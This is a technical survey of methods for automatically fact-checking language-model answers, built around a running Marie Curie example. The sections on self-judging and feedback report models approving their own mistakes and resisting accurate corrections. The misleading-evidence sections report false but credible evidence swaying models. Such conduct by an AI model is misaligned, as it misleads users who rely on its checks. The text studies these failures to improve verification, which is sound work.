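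Search results also change, so two checks of the same claim may use different evidence. Zheng and colleagues used a fixed local collection during training partly to avoid this. Even a small change in the query can alter the results. When Rajendhran and colleagues compared searches by claim with searches by sentence, only 17% of the links from the claim searches also appeared in the sentence searches. Anyone who may need to defend a verdict later should save the queries and the text of the pages, with the date.

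The same statement can appear on several pages without several people having checked it. Some repetition is easy to detect because the links are identical. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that earlier methods collected for an answer were repeats. It is harder to notice when two websites have copied the same text. One of them may even have published output from the chatbot being checked, in which case the checker could use the model's own text to confirm its mistake.

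Older sources, such as the Scientific American report of November 1911, can help with historical claims because they can't have been copied from a chatbot. The modern accounts of the vote differ by a day on its date, which is a small sign that they don't all come from the same text, but they agree that Curie lost.

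## Judging a claim against the evidence found

Once a program has found evidence on a claim, a checker decides whether the evidence settles it. The checker reads the claim and a few passages, then returns a label, usually with a short reason. Suppose the claim is that Marie Curie was elected to the French Academy of Sciences in 1911, and a passage about that year's vote reads "Branly won the second round by 30 votes to 28." The checker should label the claim "contradicted" and could give the reason that someone else won the seat. It has to infer that Curie stood in this vote, because the passage doesn't name her.

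### Two labels or three

Many checkers use only two labels, supported and not supported. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a small checker with these two labels, merging contradicted claims with those that merely lacked support because contradictions were rare in their test data. Wang and colleagues showed in their comparison that using two labels also makes the task easier.

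The Curie answer shows what the merger costs. Suppose a search on three of its claims returns the following (the choice of passages is invented):

| Claim | What the passages contain | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | The Nobel Prize website names her as the only winner | Supported | Supported |
| She was elected to the French Academy of Sciences in 1911 | She lost the vote to Branly | Not supported | Contradicted |
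| She was born in 1867 | An account of her prizes, with no birth date | Not supported | Not settled |

With only two labels, the correct birth year and the false claim about the election are both marked "not supported". A user who reads that as "false" would remove or change a true statement. With a third label, the user would know to correct the claim about the election and search again for the birth year.

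A claim's absence from a source counts against it only if the source should be complete on that subject. The Nobel Prize website lists every laureate, so a person missing from the 1911 chemistry page did not win that prize. An account of Curie's prizes need not include her birth year, so leaving it out is not evidence against a claim about when she was born.

*FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that labels each source, instead of each claim, as supporting the claim, not supporting it or irrelevant, and shows a reason for each label. A claim's score is the number of supporting sources divided by the number of all sources, so an irrelevant page lowers the score as much as one that contradicts the claim. For example, if one page gives Curie's birth year and two discuss only her prizes, a claim that states the correct year scores 0.33.

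### General models and small trained checkers

A checker can be a general language model that follows written instructions, or a small model trained for this one task. A general model can explain its verdict and follow special rules, such as using three labels. MiniCheck, one of the small models, returns a number between 0 and 1 with no explanation. A score above 0.5 counts as support.

To train MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues needed examples in which it is easy to misjudge whether a document supports a claim. They had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that establish a fact only when read together, and then a document that included both. Leaving out one sentence of the pair produced a similar document that no longer supported the fact. They made more examples by removing sentences one at a time from real documents. They trained the best version on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from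 an existing collection.

The test used about 13,000 human-labelled examples from ten datasets and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
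| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 74.7% | $0.24 |

MiniCheck was almost as accurate as GPT-4 and more than 400 times cheaper, but both made many mistakes. On one dataset, built from questions that experts wrote, both scored about 59%.

Some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including most of those in the MiniCheck test. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 examples with no clear right answer, together about 16% of the total. One verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

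Cleaning the data moved a newer, 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck from second to fifth among nine checkers. OpenAI's o1, with nine worked examples in its prompt, had the highest macro-F1, 88.7, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. Worked examples take little effort to add, and they improved all but one of the 12 general models. Seo and colleagues used four language models to select the labels they rechecked. They left those four out of the ranking, but the selection may still have favoured checkers that reason in a similar way.

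o1 outscored MiniCheck by more on harder claims. On scientific claims, o1 scored 93.2 and MiniCheck 89.8. On CoverBench, a set of claims that require several steps of reasoning, often over tables or structured data, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3. Training on multi-step examples raised a similar small model's CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0, still below o1's. A developer could use a small checker when one passage plainly settles a claim, and a larger model when checking the claim requires combining several passages.

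A claim's subject also affects which mistakes a checker makes. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), the most common error on general subjects was being misled by words that the claim and the evidence share. "Pierre Curie was elected to the French Academy of Sciences in 1905" shares most of its words with the false claim about Marie, so a checker prone to this error could easily accept the claim. On scientific claims, 41% of the errors occurred because the checker was too cautious and refused to count a claim as supported unless the evidence explicitly stated every part of it.

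### Judging one's own answers

Developers often use the same model to write an answer and to check it, because that is simple and needs only one API. But if the model has learned something false, it may write that in an answer and then approve it.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, tested this on short answers to factual questions. In their system, one model writes the first search query from the question alone, so that the search isn't based on an answer that may be wrong. It summarises up to three search results, notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing, and uses these notes to write the next query. After three rounds, the same model reads everything it has collected and returns true or false with an explanation.

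In one study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered 300 questions from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and then judged all three sets of answers. GPT-3.5 judged 81% of its own answers correct without any evidence and 64% correct with search. The average word overlap between its answers and the reference answers was 0.63, and GPT-4, which could see the reference answers, accepted 67%.

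The full results suggest something broader than a bias toward the model's own answers, which is how Badshah and colleagues describe the 81%. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted, first without search and then with it.

| Answers written by | Accepted by GPT-4 with the reference | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 81% → 64% | 75% → 70% | 74% → 65% |
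| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 88% → 63% | 79% → 63% | 76% → 63% |
| Gemini | 67% | 86% → 63% | 80% → 64% | 85% → 67% |

Without search, GPT-3.5 accepted the other models' answers even more often than its own. It seems to have accepted almost anything plausible. Gemini is a better example of a model favouring its own answers, because it accepted 85% of them and only about 75% of the other models'.

Three graduate researchers also labelled the answers by hand. Cohen's kappa compares each model's verdicts with the researchers' majority verdict, answer by answer, and measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Without search, Gemini's kappa was 0.26 on its own answers and almost 0.6 on those of the other two models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers about as poorly on their own answers as on the other models' answers.

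Search raised agreement, measured by kappa, in all nine pairings of judge and answering model. When judging their own answers, GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.38 to 0.91 and Gemini from 0.26 to 0.67. With evidence available, a judge's ability mattered more than whether it had written the answer. On GPT-4o-mini's answers, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini both reached 0.91, but GPT-3.5 reached only 0.60.

The instructions let a model approve its own mistakes, because the judge may accept an answer that matches what it learned in training when the evidence is inconclusive. A model that learned that Curie was an elected member could make that claim in its answer and then use the same error to confirm it. It would be safer to require the "not settled" label whenever the passages are inconclusive.

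Badshah and colleagues examined 100 verdicts that differed from the human majority. They attributed 13% to the judge falling back on its own knowledge when the evidence was unclear, 32% to faulty reasoning about accurate evidence, and 23% to the system misunderstanding the question. A full check used ten model calls and three searches, which took about 26 seconds and cost less than half a cent with GPT-4o-mini.

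### A checker from another developer

The SAGE results give only limited support for bringing in another company's model. GPT-4o-mini judged Gemini's answers better than Gemini did, with a kappa of 0.75 against 0.67, but GPT-3.5 judged them slightly worse than Gemini did. A further experiment on GPT-4o-mini's answers compared several ways of judging them:

| Method | Kappa on AmbigQA | Kappa on questions that combine facts |
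|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone, no search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, no search | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Majority of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, no search | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini with one search | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the full three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Different models helped more than repeated verdicts from one model, but a single search helped more than either.

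Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, provide stronger evidence for using a second developer's model. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Zhipu's GLM-4 to write news stories from prompts that contained errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final. They then split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims and had both models check every claim, at first without search. Each model could call a claim true or false, or decline to decide.

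Both models made fewer mistakes on the other's stories, but the two sets of stories may not have been equally hard. It is fairer to compare two checkers on the same stories:

| Stories written by | Checked by | Claims decided | Wrong verdicts, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 382 of 697 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 297 of 697 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 354 of 640 | 4.2% |
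| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 415 of 640 | 2.2% |

On both sets of stories, the model that hadn't written them was wrong about half as often as the one that had. GLM-4 may have done better on GPT-4o's stories by deciding only the easier claims, but GPT-4o decided more of the claims in GLM-4's stories than GLM-4 did and still made fewer mistakes. This fits Tan and colleagues' earlier finding that models from different families seldom repeat each other's consistent errors.

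However, the researchers had planted many of the falsehoods through their prompts. Mistakes that come from a model's own false beliefs are probably harder to spot. All the models in these two studies are also well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

### Fewer undecided claims, more wrong verdicts

Yao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o up to five search results for each of the 697 claims from its own stories, using the claim as the query. The share of undecided claims fell from 45% to 16%, but the share of wrong verdicts rose from 4.7% to 13%.

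| | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong verdict | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| Undecided | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

Search made the model much better at rejecting false claims but worse at recognising true ones. It wrongly rejected 24 true claims, up from four, and left more true claims undecided. It also accepted more than twice as many false claims as before.

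About three quarters of the claims in this test were false, which makes search look better than it would on an ordinary answer. If 90 of an answer's 100 claims were true and the same error rates applied, the model without search would catch about four of the ten false claims and wrongly reject two true ones. With search, it would catch seven but wrongly reject 13, so most of its "false" verdicts would be mistakes.

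Poor search results caused most of the 92 wrong verdicts. Irrelevant results led to 55 and empty searches to ten, while faulty reasoning led to the other 27. Boonsanong and colleagues similarly attributed 53% of 30 errors by their own tool to the evidence, 27% to badly written claims and 20% to the verdict. A false claim often makes a poor query, as the searches on Curie's election showed, so a system that rewrites its queries might do better.

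It is also risky to treat a lack of search results as evidence that a claim is false. The search returned nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. Yao and colleagues suspect that an empty list in the prompt led it to guess that the claim was false. That guess was likely to be right because most of the claims were false, but it would usually be wrong for an answer that was mostly true.

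A check that uses no evidence can do better than one that searches for it. In the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues, a method based on Google searches had an AUROC of 0.779 on GPT-4o-mini's answers to trivia questions, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.836. The model was already strong on most of this material, so weak search results could easily make the check less accurate overall.

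### Misleading evidence

A "supported" verdict means that a claim agrees with the passages found, so it is a guide to truth only if those passages are right. The way a checker combines sources can increase the risk of error. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if any one document supports it, so a single blog post saying that Curie won her election would be enough to mark that claim as supported, however many accurate histories contradict it.

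False evidence that looks credible easily sways language models. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 4,800 false claims about health, sport, technology and other subjects. The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without misleading evidence. The evidence raised the scores by 93% on average.

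GPT-5's average score on the most subtle false claims rose too, from 1.94 to 3.91, which moved it from disbelief to belief. A single piece of evidence raised its scores by 85%. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations when users asked questions such as whether to get vaccinated.

Turning on reasoning raised Qwen-turbo's belief in the false claims by about 23%. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the material they are given is coherent than to whether it fits their existing knowledge. They tested only Qwen-turbo both with and without reasoning, so the result may not apply to other models.

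The experiment was a severe test because the models couldn't search for other sources, while a checker with search might also find accurate pages on the same subject. But human experts rated 89.5% of the misleading evidence as credible, so a person reviewing the checker's work might not notice the problem either.

### Defences against misleading evidence

Wan and colleagues tried warning the checker before it reads the evidence. Another model writes the warning, which describes what the evidence seems designed to make the reader believe and how, for example through selective quotation. This reduced average belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models.

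The warnings undid only part of the damage. GPT-5 gave the subtle claims a score of 3.91 without warnings and 2.81 with warnings written by GPT-4.1, still well above the 1.94 it gave without any evidence. The score was 3.37 with warnings from GPT-5 itself and 3.51 with warnings from the open model Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it had also helped prepare the test material.

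These scores cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the warnings also make a checker distrust good evidence. This could be a serious side effect, since honest evidence for a true claim is also meant to persuade. Anyone who adopts the method should test it on true claims too.

The SAGE results showed that more searching protects against weak evidence, though perhaps not against deliberate deception. In Badshah and colleagues' system, having the model check whether the results are relevant and sufficient raised the kappa for a single search on AmbigQA from 0.66 to 0.74. But the system does not measure how reliable a source is, so it cannot discount several pages that repeat the same mistake.

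The tool by Boonsanong and colleagues lets users exclude types of source, such as blogs and social media, and immediately recalculates the score. Someone checking a medical answer could keep only scientific articles and government websites. The published tests measured the tool's overall accuracy, not the effect of this filter. The filter would remove the blog post about Curie's election, but not a mistake in a source the user trusts.

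## Revising an answer with outside evidence

If an answer says that Marie Curie won the Academy's 1911 vote and evidence shows that she lost, the false sentence must be rewritten without damaging the true ones around it. A language model can do this if the prompt contains both the answer and the evidence, but it may also change things that were right.

### How CRITIC works

In CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, one model writes an answer, checks it with tools and corrects it, guided by worked examples in the prompt. The model can repeat the checking and correcting up to a set number of rounds.

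1. The model writes a first answer, y₀.
2. It examines the current answer, yᵢ, with the help of the tools and writes a critique, cᵢ.
3. If the critique finds the answer correct, the program returns yᵢ and stops.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, yᵢ₊₁, from a prompt that contains the question, the old answer and the critique.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to n rounds, then returns the latest answer.

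The critique starts with the fixed question "What's the problem with the above answer?" The worked examples teach the model to reply in two parts. Under "Plausibility", it checks that the answer is the right type, such as a year for a question that calls for one. Under "Truthfulness", it searches for the question and then for the proposed answer, comments on each result and decides whether to search again. Finally, it repeats the question and gives "the most possible answer".

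The fixed question implies that the answer has a problem. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that challenging a model's answer lowers its performance, so this wording could push a model into changing a correct answer. The worked examples offer some protection, since in one of them, about the hockey player Maurice Richard, the search supports the answer and the model repeats it unchanged.

For factual questions, the tool is a Google search. The program opens the first result and extracts at most 400 characters, roughly 65 words, from the part of the page that matches Google's snippet. Gou and colleagues allowed up to seven interactions with the tool and three rounds of correction. They also used a simpler stopping rule than the one in step 3, ending early if the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row.

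### One round on the Curie answer

Suppose a user asked who Marie Curie was and received the Curie answer. In CRITIC, the model chooses what to look up, because the answer isn't split into claims. A successful round might go as follows (the queries and the choice of extracts are invented, but the facts in them are real).

| Step | What the model writes | What the search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The question asks about a person, and the answer describes one | No search |
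| First search | Who was Marie Curie? | Her birth in Warsaw in 1867 and her two Nobel Prizes |
| Second search | Marie Curie elected French Academy of Sciences 1911 | Her 1911 Nobel Prize, with nothing about an election |
| Third search | Marie Curie Academy of Sciences 1911 vote result | She stood for a vacant seat and lost by two votes |
| Critique | The evidence contradicts the sentence about the Academy | No search |
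| Correction | The whole answer again, now with "In 1911 she also stood for the French Academy of Sciences, and lost by two votes." | No search |

The program stops if the second round produces the same text. But the first search confirms four of the five claims, so a less thorough model might treat the answer as supported at that point and never look up the election.

The correction step could also change or drop a true sentence, because the model rewrites the whole answer and the algorithm doesn't compare the new version with the old one. This matters much more for a text of several paragraphs than for an answer that is a single name.

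### Results with and without search

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC in early 2023 on 500 questions from each of three datasets: AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions with several accepted answers), TriviaQA (trivia) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The models they used are long out of date. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

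| Model | First answer | CRITIC without search | CRITIC with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 43.5 | 43.0 | 50.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 60.8 | 60.1 | 67.1 |

ChatGPT gained 7.7 points with search and 2.3 without it. The other models gained essentially nothing or got slightly worse without search. In the version without search, the model followed the same prompt but made up the search results itself, so its revisions used no outside evidence.

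CRITIC improved ChatGPT's scores by over 10 points on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA but by only 2.5 on TriviaQA, where a majority vote over ten samples did almost as well (81.3 against CRITIC's 81.7). The results only partly support Gou and colleagues' conclusion that CRITIC works better with more powerful models. ChatGPT gained more than text-davinci-003, but among the LLaMA models the middle size gained the most (10.4 points) and the largest gained the least (6.3).

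They also report an oracle setting, in which the program compares each answer with the reference answer and revises only the wrong ones. ChatGPT's gain rises to 12.4 points and text-davinci-003's to 10.3. These figures show how much more revision could achieve if it never changed a right answer. Users can't expect the same gains, because someone who needs to check an answer doesn't have the reference.

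### Fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

A test on school mathematics gives the clearest count of how often revision makes correct answers wrong. ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve the problems and received the results of running them. Its first programs gave the wrong answer to 363 of 1,319 problems. Revision with CRITIC corrected 117 of these but made 41 of the 956 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 76 problems, or about 5.8 percentage points.

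The same accounting applies to any revision method. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong, f the share of wrong claims that revision fixes, and s the share of right claims that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = e × f − (1 − e) × s

In the mathematics test, revision fixed 32% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.3% of the right ones. At those rates, revision helps only if more than about 12% of the claims are wrong. If 5% were wrong, it would fix 1.6 claims in every 100 and spoil 4.1. Rates for factual claims will differ, but the more accurate the original answer, the fewer correct claims a revision method can spoil and still improve it.

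For factual questions, Gou and colleagues examined 100 HotpotQA cases that CRITIC had apparently got wrong:

| What they found | Share |
|---|---|
| Right answer that didn't match the dataset's wording | 37% |
| Refusal to answer for lack of evidence | 12% |
| Faulty reasoning | 10% |
| Right first answer that CRITIC made wrong | 10% |
| Wrong label in the dataset | 10% |
| False or misread facts | 7% |
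| Answer to a different question | 7% |
| Empty or unfinished answer | 5% |
| Out-of-date label in the dataset | 2% |

Almost half of these "errors" were right answers that didn't match the dataset's. CRITIC had introduced ten of the 51 real errors. False or misread facts fell from 36% of errors before revision to 7% after it, but these are shares of the errors at each stage, not of all answers.

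In one case, revision made a correct answer wrong. The question was about the city of the conference in which the Tennessee Volunteers football team plays. The model correctly answered Birmingham, and its search confirmed that the conference has its headquarters there. The model then concluded that it had answered the wrong question and changed the answer to Knoxville, where the university is.

In another case, the model named Darryl Keen as the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire. The search showed that he had retired in July 2021 and that Alex Woodman had taken over that September, so the model changed its answer to Woodman. The dataset still listed Keen, so the better answer received a low score.

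Even some of the successes are doubtful. One question was whether the musician Badly Drawn Boy or the band Wolf Alice has more instruments per person. CRITIC changed the answer from Wolf Alice to Badly Drawn Boy, which matched the reference, and Gou and colleagues present this as a correction of faulty reasoning. But the revised text describes Wolf Alice as four people with one instrument, although the evidence mentions a guitarist, a bassist and a drummer. Scoring only the final name misses this mistake, which a check of every claim in the text would count.

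### How well the critique detects errors

In a separate test, Gou and colleagues measured whether CRITIC's critiques could tell ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. The model rated each answer from A ("absolutely correct") to D ("absolutely wrong"), and the score combined the probabilities of the four letters:

score = (4 × p_A + 3 × p_B + 2 × p_C + 1 × p_D) / 10

If the four probabilities add up to 1, the score ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. It can rank answers, but it is not the probability that an answer is true.

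| Method | AmbigNQ: accuracy / AUROC | TriviaQA: accuracy / AUROC | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every answer true | 0.532 / – | 0.864 / – | 0.409 / – |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.625 / 0.668 | 0.838 / 0.731 | 0.540 / 0.713 |
| Self-consistency over 20 samples | – / 0.760 | – / 0.745 | – / 0.831 |
| CRITIC | 0.730 / 0.810 | 0.882 / 0.818 | 0.765 / 0.831 |

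CRITIC was clearly the best method on AmbigNQ. On HotpotQA, its AUROC of 0.831 only tied with that of self-consistency, which needs no search. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 0.882, compared with 0.864 for calling every answer true, a difference of nine answers in 500.

The choice of baseline matters on HotpotQA too. Asking the model about its own answer was 54% accurate, which Gou and colleagues call slightly better than guessing. But about 59% of the answers were wrong, so calling every answer false would have been more accurate. The paper also lists an AUROC of 0 for calling every answer true. The table leaves this out because a method that gives every answer the same score can't rank them, and its AUROC is usually given as 0.5.

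The result is hard to reproduce on GPT-6 Astra because the API doesn't return the token probabilities that the score requires. A user could ask for just the letter, but many answers would then tie. The test also used short answers, so it doesn't show whether one critique can find a single false sentence in a long text.

### Smaller edits with RARR

An earlier system took more care to preserve the text. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used PaLM, a Google language model, but gave the decision to revise and the rewriting to separate prompts:

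1. The model writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking. It does this three times, and the program pools the questions.
2. For each question, the program searches Google, takes five pages and keeps the most relevant extract of up to four sentences.
3. An agreement prompt asks what answer the passage implies, what answer the extract implies, and whether the two match.
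4. If they don't match, an edit prompt has the model identify the words to change and then rewrite the passage with as few changes as possible.
5. The program rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

The system handles one extract at a time and applies each edit to the latest version of the passage. It also returns up to five extracts as evidence for the final text.

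Gao and colleagues measured how much of the original survived:

preservation = 1 − (characters changed / characters in the original)

A revision scores 0 for preservation if human judges decide that it doesn't fully preserve the intent of the original. The Curie answer has 220 characters. Changing "elected to" into "rejected by" takes four character insertions, deletions or substitutions, so preservation would be 0.98. Replacing the sentence with the fuller version from the CRITIC round takes about 43 changes and gives 0.80. Adding that she lost "to Édouard Branly" would bring the total to about 61, and RARR would reject the edit as too large, even though it is true.

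The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia text. Support is the percentage of sentences that human judges found fully backed by the evidence, before and after revision.

| Original text | RARR: support | RARR: preservation | EFEC: support | EFEC: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 |
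| Replies in a conversation | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 |

EFEC gained more support but preserved little of the original, often cutting a passage to one sentence. An editor could reach 100% support by replacing the answer with a copy of a web page, so a support score is of little use without a preservation score.

RARR left more than half of the sentences without full support. Gao and colleagues revised 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them and still preserved 88% of the text, so a better editor could evidently do more. Some of the unsupported sentences may also be true, since the score measures agreement with the evidence found.

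Without the agreement prompt, the system edited the passage in response to every extract, including irrelevant ones. For example, one passage attributed the arrival of a starfish at the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. An extract about how marine species spread in general mentioned ships' ballast water, and the system changed the cause to ballast water.

Misleading extracts caused mistakes even with the agreement prompt. For example, the system changed the network given for the television series *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC, which originally aired it, to MeTV, because a page advertised the series on MeTV.

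RARR also fails to make the other changes that a correction requires. In one passage, Homer Simpson had five fingers and needed only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but still had him needing only one hand. If the Curie answer went on to describe her work as a member of the Academy, correcting only the statement about her election would leave that later sentence false.

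When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, RARR usually leaves it in, while CRITIC sometimes withdraws it. In one example, a model using CRITIC was asked how many of the 23 athletics titles at the 1904 Olympics Americans won. It first answered 22, but its searches found nothing useful, so it changed its answer to say that the evidence was insufficient. The correct number is 21, so this removed a false claim, but the same rule would also delete true claims after a poor search. Labeling such claims "not settled" would avoid both leaving them in unmarked and deleting true ones. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) still compared newer methods with RARR.

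### Searching before answering

A system can collect evidence first and put it in the prompt, instead of correcting an answer afterwards. *Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) does this with a program called LLM-Augmenter. The program retrieves evidence for the user's question, and ChatGPT writes a reply based on it. The program then measures the word overlap between the reply and the evidence. If the overlap is too low, the program adds a fixed message to the prompt: "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again."

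The main measure, Knowledge F1, is the word overlap with the evidence that people had used when the dataset was made.

| Task | ChatGPT alone | With evidence | With evidence and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about news | 26.7 | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| Customer service | 31.3 | 34.1 | 37.4 |

The customer service result was almost the same (37.1) when ChatGPT wrote its own criticism in place of the fixed message. The fixed message doesn't identify the error, so the gain may come largely from trying again and keeping a reply that passes the test.

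A reply that shares most of its words with the evidence can pass the overlap test and still contradict that evidence. Feedback lengthened the customer-service replies from about 33 words to 45 on average and made them slightly less similar to the replies people had written. In a separate comparison, human raters found LLM-Augmenter's replies more useful than ChatGPT's, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

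The three systems divide the work differently:

| | CRITIC | LLM-Augmenter | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it searches | After the first answer | Before the first answer | After the first answer |
| What triggers a revision | The model's own critique | A low overlap score | A disagreement between the text and an extract |
| What the model receives | The old answer, the search results and the critique | The evidence and a short message | The passage, one question and one extract |
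| What the model writes | A whole new answer | A whole new answer | A small edit |

Searching before the model answers can prevent the error, but the search can cover only what the question suggests. A search for "Who was Marie Curie?" may return a page that doesn't mention the Academy, and the model may then add from memory that she was elected to it. A check after the model answers can search for the election because the claim is already in the answer.

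In Gou and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT averaged an F1 of 61.6 with ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching before it answers. It averaged 62.1 with no search and 69.8 with CRITIC. On TriviaQA, ReAct lowered the score from 79.2 to 69.8. The search tool returned very short extracts, and relying on them may have led the model to ignore information from its training. Checking ReAct's answers with CRITIC raised the average to 68.0, so searching again after answering still helped.

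Models don't reliably request outside evidence when they need it. In a customer service test by Peng and colleagues, ChatGPT could request evidence but did so in only 24% of cases. Its replies overlapped with the reference evidence more than replies written without outside evidence, but less than replies written when the program always supplied it.

### Revising without outside evidence

Asking a model to review its own answer is cheaper than searching, but the experiments on judging showed that a model may approve its own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-review by having the model answer, review its answer, then answer again with the review in its prompt. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

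| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Two reviews at most, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
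| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The last column is for an oracle setting like CRITIC's, in which the program uses the correct answers to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues show that this setting explains the large gains in some earlier studies of self-correction. On multiple-choice questions, this also reveals to the model that its last choice was wrong, which makes the next guess easier. When the program did not use the correct answers, no model improved on its first answer in any of the tests.

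The request for a review probably contributed a lot to GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on common-sense questions. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so being asked to find problems could push the model towards one of them. Given a milder instruction to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each test after two reviews.

A fair comparison also has to account for the extra computation. Huang and colleagues found that a debate among three copies of a model, using nine responses in total, solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, while a majority vote over nine responses solved 88.2%.

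*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that models had difficulty finding reasoning errors but could correct an error when told where it was. For factual claims, evidence that contradicts a specific sentence shows where the error is and usually provides the correct fact as well.

These were models from 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), training now teaches the company's reasoning models to recognise their mistakes before they respond. This should help with slips in arithmetic or logic, but it is less likely to help with false facts the models learned in training, because their reasoning may still look correct.

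### Models that resist good feedback

A model may also fail to act on a correct critique. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, on nine tasks ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer and all earlier attempts, and explained the mistake without revealing the solution. A filter masked the correct answer if it appeared in the explanation anyway. The tested model had up to ten rounds to improve.

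Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Every model stayed below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the good feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options even after feedback that those options were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then had another model, o4-mini, sort the remaining failures by cause. On TriviaQA, it attributed about 72% of Claude 3.7's failures to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude 3.7 didn't use it. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

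Part of that 72% may come from models not knowing the correct answer rather than resisting the feedback. The feedback in this experiment deliberately left out the correct answer, so a model that didn't know who held an office in a given year, for example, couldn't learn the name from being told it was wrong. A passage from a search usually contains the correct fact, so a model revising the Curie answer only has to copy the result of the vote. The study therefore doesn't show how often models ignore evidence that states the answer.

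To force the models to try something new, Jiang and colleagues drew 25 answers at a higher temperature and discarded those that repeated earlier attempts. This raised accuracy, but not to the level that full use of the feedback would have reached. The researchers found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's initial confidence, how well known the subject was or how many reasoning steps the problem needed, and the cause remains unknown. A program should check the revised sentence against the same evidence again rather than assume that the correction has worked.

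### Models that search while they answer

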